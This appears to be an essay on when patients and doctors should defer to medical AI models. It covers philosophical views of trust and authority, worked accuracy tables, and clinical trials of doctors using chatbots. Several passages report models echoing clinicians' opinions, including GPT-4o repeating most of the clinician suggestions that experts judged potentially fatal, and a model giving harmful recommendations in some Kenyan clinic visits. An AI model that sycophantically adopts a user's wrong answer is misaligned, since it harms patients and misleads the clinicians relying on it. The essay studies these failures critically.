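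The critics have interests too. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes opposition mainly to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Everyone who signed the Utah board's letter was a doctor or a physician assistant. The Cicero Institute's founder, meanwhile, also co-founded Palantir, an AI software company. These interests on both sides don't show whether the board was right that every refill needs a new review.

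A licence gives a doctor some independence from her employer. If a hospital tells her to discharge patients too early, she can refuse because complying might lose her the licence she needs to practise anywhere. A model has no comparable reason to resist an instruction from the company that runs it, so its independence depends on how that company trained it.

### Can a model betray anyone?

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that to trust someone is to make yourself vulnerable to their possible ill will, or lack of good will, without expecting either. An alarm clock has no good or ill will, so its owner can rely on it but not trust it.

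A user can rely on a model, but she can't trust it in Baier's sense unless it is capable of good or ill will. She can still trust the company that provides it, which can betray her by breaking a promise to keep her conversations private. She should pay attention to what the company has promised, since few companies promise that a model's answers are true.

Trust in an expert's good will is most useful in situations nobody planned for. A doctor who reads a new warning about a drug may phone the patients who take it, although no rule requires her to and none of them asked. A company could program its system to send such warnings, but somebody would have to think of it first. Good will matters much less for a single question, such as whether two drugs interact, because the patient mainly needs the right answer.

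Some philosophers think science needs trust because researchers constantly use results they can't check themselves. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque AI systems cannot be trusted in this way, because trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. She also argues that people can't properly take on responsibility for these systems. In reply, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, denies that scientists need AI to be fully transparent before they can trust science that uses it. Scientists can't fully see their colleagues' thinking either, though they can ask a colleague to defend her result and hold her responsible if she made it up.

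### Can a source be an authority if it answers to nobody?

Philosophers usually expect an epistemic authority to know or understand the subject, not just to give accurate answers. They also usually think knowledge requires belief, and models may not have beliefs. Yet people depend on models much as they depend on human authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reports that the philosopher Rico Hauswald sees three ways to resolve this conflict: deny that models are authorities, accept that they have mental states such as beliefs, or change the definition of epistemic authority.

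Hauswald redefines deferring to a model as treating its outputs as signs of what is true that are strong enough to justify adopting the beliefs they suggest. For him, this is reasonable if the outputs are reliably connected to the truth, even if the model understands nothing and isn't accountable to anyone.

The first of Mizrahi's two arguments against this is that models are "bullshit machines". In philosophy, bullshit is speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that a source of it doesn't deserve the respect owed to an authority. But a source can be reliable without any concern for the truth, as a pocket calculator is. Tests can show whether a model's answers are reliable, and GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers to 50 physics problems are hard to dismiss.

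Mizrahi also argues that models can't be authorities worthy of respect because they can't take responsibility for what they produce or be held accountable for it. This is a stronger reason not to call a model an authority than not to believe it. A student can learn anatomy from a textbook whose author is dead and can't answer for any errors in it. Mizrahi could reply that a publisher and a profession are still accountable for the book, but a company might be accountable for a model in the same way.

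Sparrow (2025) similarly argues in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. That seems right about promises and assurances, which are worth little if nobody will stand by them, but too strong as a claim about evidence. If a model has correctly identified 95 of the last 100 rashes of a certain kind, its answer about the next one is good evidence, even if its maker disclaims all responsibility.

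Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Majszak and Sartori argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes setting the definitions aside and reasoning about models as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are. A patient could then ask the same questions about a model that she would ask about a human adviser, such as how often it has been right and who gains if she believes it.

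In *Experts or Authorities?*, Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions, and that these systems can have only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. They add that a person who uses a system properly can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. This hybrid also includes someone who can answer for the result.

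A hybrid of person and model works only as well as the person uses the model, and most of the people who consulted a chatbot in the trial by Bean and colleagues used it badly. A doctor who examines each of Doctronic's renewals before it goes out might count as such a hybrid. By the third stage of Utah's pilots, doctors will check only a sample, so most patients will deal with the system alone.

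## What should one do when the model and the expert disagree?

A patient whose doctor and chatbot give different answers can act on only one of them. A doctor who disagrees with a model she consults faces a similar choice, except that one of the answers is her own. Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before chatbots existed, because laypeople have always had to decide what to do with their own opinions when an expert contradicts them.

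### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's answer should replace your own reasons. On this view, if you think your cough is only a cold and your doctor tells you it is pneumonia, you should believe her and stop weighing your reasons for thinking it is a cold. Lange sets out the usual defence, the track-record argument. If a source is right more often than you are, overruling it whenever your own reasons favour a different answer will leave you with more false beliefs.

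The total-evidence view treats the authority's answer as one strong reason to add to the others. Its defenders point out that an authority can be better than you overall and still not know something you do, for example that you stopped taking your tablets last week. Critics of preemption also worry that people taught to trust a bad authority would never discover that it was bad, and that anyone who discards her own reasons is left with a belief she can't explain.

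Lange thinks these objections apply even more strongly to AI, partly because an impressive record makes users think a system has considered everything, and partly because many systems give no reasons. The second point fits a program that labels X-rays better than it fits a language model, which can produce reasons for anything. (Reasons did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.)

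Lange's own proposal is to defer to a reliable AI system by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

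He presents this as a total-evidence view, but in practice it works more like preemption with four exceptions, because a user who finds that none of them applies simply adopts the answer.

### What two verdicts are worth

Suppose a model is right on 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a doctor on 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 85% × 80% = 68% of questions and both are wrong on 15% × 20% = 3%. In the second column below, both are instead wrong on 8% of questions, an error correlation of about 0.35.

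| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 8% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 73% |
| Only the model right | 17% | 12% |
| Only the doctor right | 12% | 7% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 68 / 71 = 96% | 73 / 81 = 90% |
| Chance that the model is right when they disagree | 17 / 29 = 59% | 12 / 19 = 63% |

As with two models, shared errors make agreement less reassuring, but they also make the model slightly more likely to be right when it and the doctor disagree. However many errors they share, the model alone is right 5 percentage points more often than the doctor alone. When there are fewer disagreements, those 5 points are a larger share of them.

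Preemption and total evidence both favour the model's answer here, but they justify different levels of confidence in it. Someone who lets the model's answer replace everything else should be 85% sure of it, while someone who also counts the doctor's dissent should be only 59% sure and might reasonably order another test before starting a risky treatment.

The total-evidence view can also lead to better answers if the doctor knows when she is likely to be right. Suppose she feels sure in half of her cases, and is right in 95% of those and 65% of the rest. If the model is right 85% of the time in both halves, she should overrule it when she feels sure and follow it otherwise. She would then be right 90% of the time, rather than the 85% she would get by always following the model. But this works only if she is right more than 85% of the time when she feels sure, and Kahneman and Klein found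 that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

### A swollen calf

A woman has a sore, swollen calf, and her doctor thinks she has torn a muscle. A model that has read the doctor's notes suggests a blood clot and recommends an ultrasound. Suppose that one in ten patients with a calf like this has a clot. Suppose also that, whether or not there is a clot, the model and the doctor are each as accurate as before and their errors are independent.

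Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have a clot, and in 17 of them the model detects it and the doctor doesn't. Of the 900 without a clot, there are 108 in whom the model wrongly suggests one and the doctor correctly rules it out. When the model suggests a clot and the doctor disagrees, the chance of a clot is 17 in 125, or about 14%. The 59% in the table was an average over all disagreements. When the two disagree about an uncommon disease, whichever one suggests it is usually wrong.

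Lange's first exception would apply if the woman were pregnant and the developers had tested the model only on patients who weren't. The second partly applies, because several models in the triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. If a model recommends too many scans, its recommendation to scan is weaker evidence that the patient needs one.

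The third exception applies to almost every patient in this position, since her doctor is an authority who disagrees with the model. Under this exception, she should stop deferring to the model automatically, but it doesn't settle whom she should believe, and she still has to decide about the scan. Lange also doesn't say how close two sources must be to count as comparably reliable.

The fourth is the most useful. Perhaps the doctor saw a bruise on the calf, or the woman mentioned that she had fallen downstairs, and neither fact got into the notes. Lange suggests giving the model the missing fact and asking again. If the model still suggests a clot with the fall included, the disagreement is more worrying.

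None of the exceptions covers the consequences of a wrong answer. An ultrasound is quick and painless, while a clot that travels to the lungs can kill. At a 14% chance of a clot, the scan is worth having if missing a clot would be more than about six times as bad as scanning someone needlessly. So the woman should probably have the scan, even though her doctor is probably right.

### Do doctors do better with a model?

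In *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that groups combining the two did best. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) report in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that the physicians' errors in that study differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. That probably explains much of the benefit of combining them.

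Giving a doctor a chatbot doesn't automatically produce this benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians who had it must have left much of its advice unused.

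One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt a model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with theirs and criticise both. On the same cases, physicians who saw the system's opinion first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% unaided and 82% after seeing its opinion. The system alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than the physicians who used it.

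Help from a model also raised scores in two more recent comparisons. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with live AI assistance and 65% without. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care doctors wrote plans, then read a model's recommendations and could revise their plans. The share of plans that fully matched the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and on specialist cases it doubled to 60.4%. The advice improved the ratings of 25.5% of plans and worsened those of 3.0%. Some of this gain might come from looking at a case twice, but most of the changes were additions, which suggests the advice mainly reminded doctors of things they had left out.

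It is harder to show that a doctor with a model beats the model alone. A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that she doesn't always. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to show where the loss occurs. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and citations from a system called CORA, and then gave a final answer. The published counts imply these results for different ways of combining the two:

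| Answer used | Correct out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physician's first answer | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physician's final answer, after seeing CORA's | 608 (82.6%) |
| CORA's answer every time | 644 (87.5%) |
| Whichever of the two first answers was right | 692 (94.0%) |

The physicians would have done better by copying CORA than by using their own judgement, as the track-record argument implies. But the test suited preemption unusually well, because CORA was much more accurate than the physicians, and they had no patient to examine, so they knew little about each case that CORA didn't. The last row shows how much a better way of choosing between the two could add, though no one could reach that figure without knowing the answers.

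### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement or evidence should overrule it. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the physicians could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. The researchers gave half the physicians error-free suggestions and inserted serious mistakes into the suggestions for the other half. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT. Amoei and colleagues put the loss of accuracy from the bad advice at 14 to 18 percentage points. Because the comparison group had good advice, this figure doesn't measure how much worse the misled physicians did than unaided ones would have. The result suggests that a course on AI's weaknesses isn't enough protection.

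Experience makes experts less likely to be misled by a model's wrong answer, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

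Doctors can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI system read images more accurately than most of them. Its help still didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. The system helped most when its confidence was high and the radiologist was unsure.

The dermatology physicians failed to correct themselves in 61 of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong and CORA was right, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 where they had been right and CORA was wrong. The two rates are almost the same, but the physicians missed more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice, because CORA was right in far more of these disagreements.

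Citations made the physicians more willing to follow CORA, whether or not it was right. When they thought at least one citation supported its answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The figures for wrong advice come from just 23 and 25 decisions, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have judged its citations more generously. Relying on the citations was still reasonable in general, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. Doctors find it hard to reject a wrong answer with a citation that seems to support it because such citations are usually good evidence.

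### When the expert sways the model

The expert's opinion can also influence the model. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after seeing them, and in 3% when it answered first. The instructions had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's opinion.

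This matters because a doctor may take the model's agreement as confirmation. Suppose the doctor from the earlier example shows the model her answer, and the model repeats it half the time and otherwise answers independently. If they agree, the chance that she is right is 87% instead of 96%. Disagreement is as strong a warning as before, but it happens half as often.

Some models follow a doctor's opinion much more readily than others. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult hospital cases. When a clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models became 5.4 percentage points less likely on average to include it in their own lists of possible diagnoses. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of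 the clinician's suggestions that experts had judged potentially fatal. When the notes included the correct diagnosis, every model did better, by 20.4 points on average, but some of this gain came from copying the notes. The researchers also tried telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure, and all three recovered the accuracy they had lost to bad notes.

A model may be more likely to accept a wrong answer if told that it came from a doctor. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added a line to exam questions saying that someone thought the answer was, for example, B. When that answer was wrong, a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on medical questions fell by 2 percentage points if the line cited a first-year medical student and by 36 if it cited a board-certified physician. Most of the 11 models tested were small, so large commercial models may defer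 less.

### Did patients in Kenya do better?

Written cases can't show whether patients benefit. The best evidence on that comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) provide most of the care. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that uses GPT-4o to check officers' notes during the visit and alert them to possible mistakes. In an early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

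*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Expert reviewers did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had the tool.

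Most of these patients would have recovered within two weeks whatever the officer did, so any tool had little room to improve their outcomes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which an officer named Njeri heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her find something she would normally have missed. Such a case matters greatly to the family, but trials would need far more patients to measure how often it happens. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

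The officers may also have ignored too much good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and partly followed it in 57%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

Officers didn't reliably reject bad advice either. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which a model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. The clinicians followed at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those visits, though follow-up found no patients injured by it.

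### An audit of shared errors

A hospital that wants a model to catch its doctors' mistakes needs to know whether the model makes the same ones. Amoei and colleagues propose measuring this before the hospital adopts the model. Working without help, doctors record their diagnoses and plans for a set of the hospital's own cases. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores the doctors' and the model's answers against a reference standard. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

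In a worked example of 1,000 cases by Amoei and colleagues, only the doctor is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as they would be by chance. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if this ratio is above a limit such as 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. They then suggest repeating the audit with doctors using the model, and again after every major update.

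The published counts for CORA allow a rough version of this audit. CORA and the physician were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions, or 6.0%, compared with the 3.7% expected if their errors were independent. The ratio is 1.6 and the error correlation is about 0.15, well below the 0.39 that Kohli found between models. CORA would fail the suggested limit, even though it corrected many more answers than it made wrong.

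The limit is probably too strict, because some cases are hard for everyone. The test also needs more data than most hospitals have. At the error rates in the example, Amoei and colleagues calculate that a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The worse model can also have the better ratio. A model that was wrong on 20% of cases, independently of the doctors, would have a ratio of 1, but it would share errors with them in 1.9% of cases instead of 1.5%. The proposal guards against this by also requiring the model to be accurate enough. A hospital might learn more from the plain percentages in the four groups, especially for dangerous diseases.

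### Who should answer first?

The doctor should write down her own answer before she sees the model's, and the model should get the facts of the case without her opinion. Comparing the two answers can then reveal mistakes in either, and she keeps practising a skill that Lange fears experts will lose if they always defer to the model.

The trial by Everett and colleagues didn't test what happens when the physician and the model answer separately. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first did score about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but those who answered first then pasted their answers into the model, which often repeated them. The model alone tended to outscore unaided physicians, so being swayed by it would usually have helped them. Seeing a better source first may raise the average score while making that source's errors harder to notice.

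When a doctor and the model disagree, the doctor should look for a fact that only one of them had. She can start a new conversation with the model and include what she found, such as a bruise on the calf, without saying that she thinks it is a torn muscle. A patient can ask the doctor what rules out the model's suggestion. If the doctor names a finding the model didn't have, the patient has good reason to believe the doctor. If the doctor can't, the patient has good reason to ask for a test or another opinion.

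Some disagreements can be settled without deciding whom to trust. If a lawyer and a model disagree about what a court decided, someone can read the case.

### When is a third opinion worth getting?

When the model and the expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third source breaks the tie, so the majority is right exactly as often as the third source is. In the example with independent errors, following the model is right in 59% of disagreements. Consulting a second doctor on the 29% of questions where they disagree would raise overall accuracy from 85% to 91% if she were right on 80% of them. But these questions are probably harder than average, and if she were right on fewer than 59% of them, following the model would be better.

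The third source should usually be a person, since models make many of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues also recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. She should see the patient or the record before she learns the first clinician's and the model's answers, so that her judgment stays independent. In the paper's worked example, at least 14% of cases would need a second clinician, which a busy clinic may not be able to provide.

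A clinic that can't get another opinion on every case should prioritize disagreements where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. It should also get another opinion on some cases where the doctor and model agree, such as before major surgery, because in the example with shared errors, one in ten of the answers they agree on is wrong. But if the doctor suspects a sprained wrist, the model suspects a fracture and both recommend an X-ray, nobody needs a third opinion before taking it.
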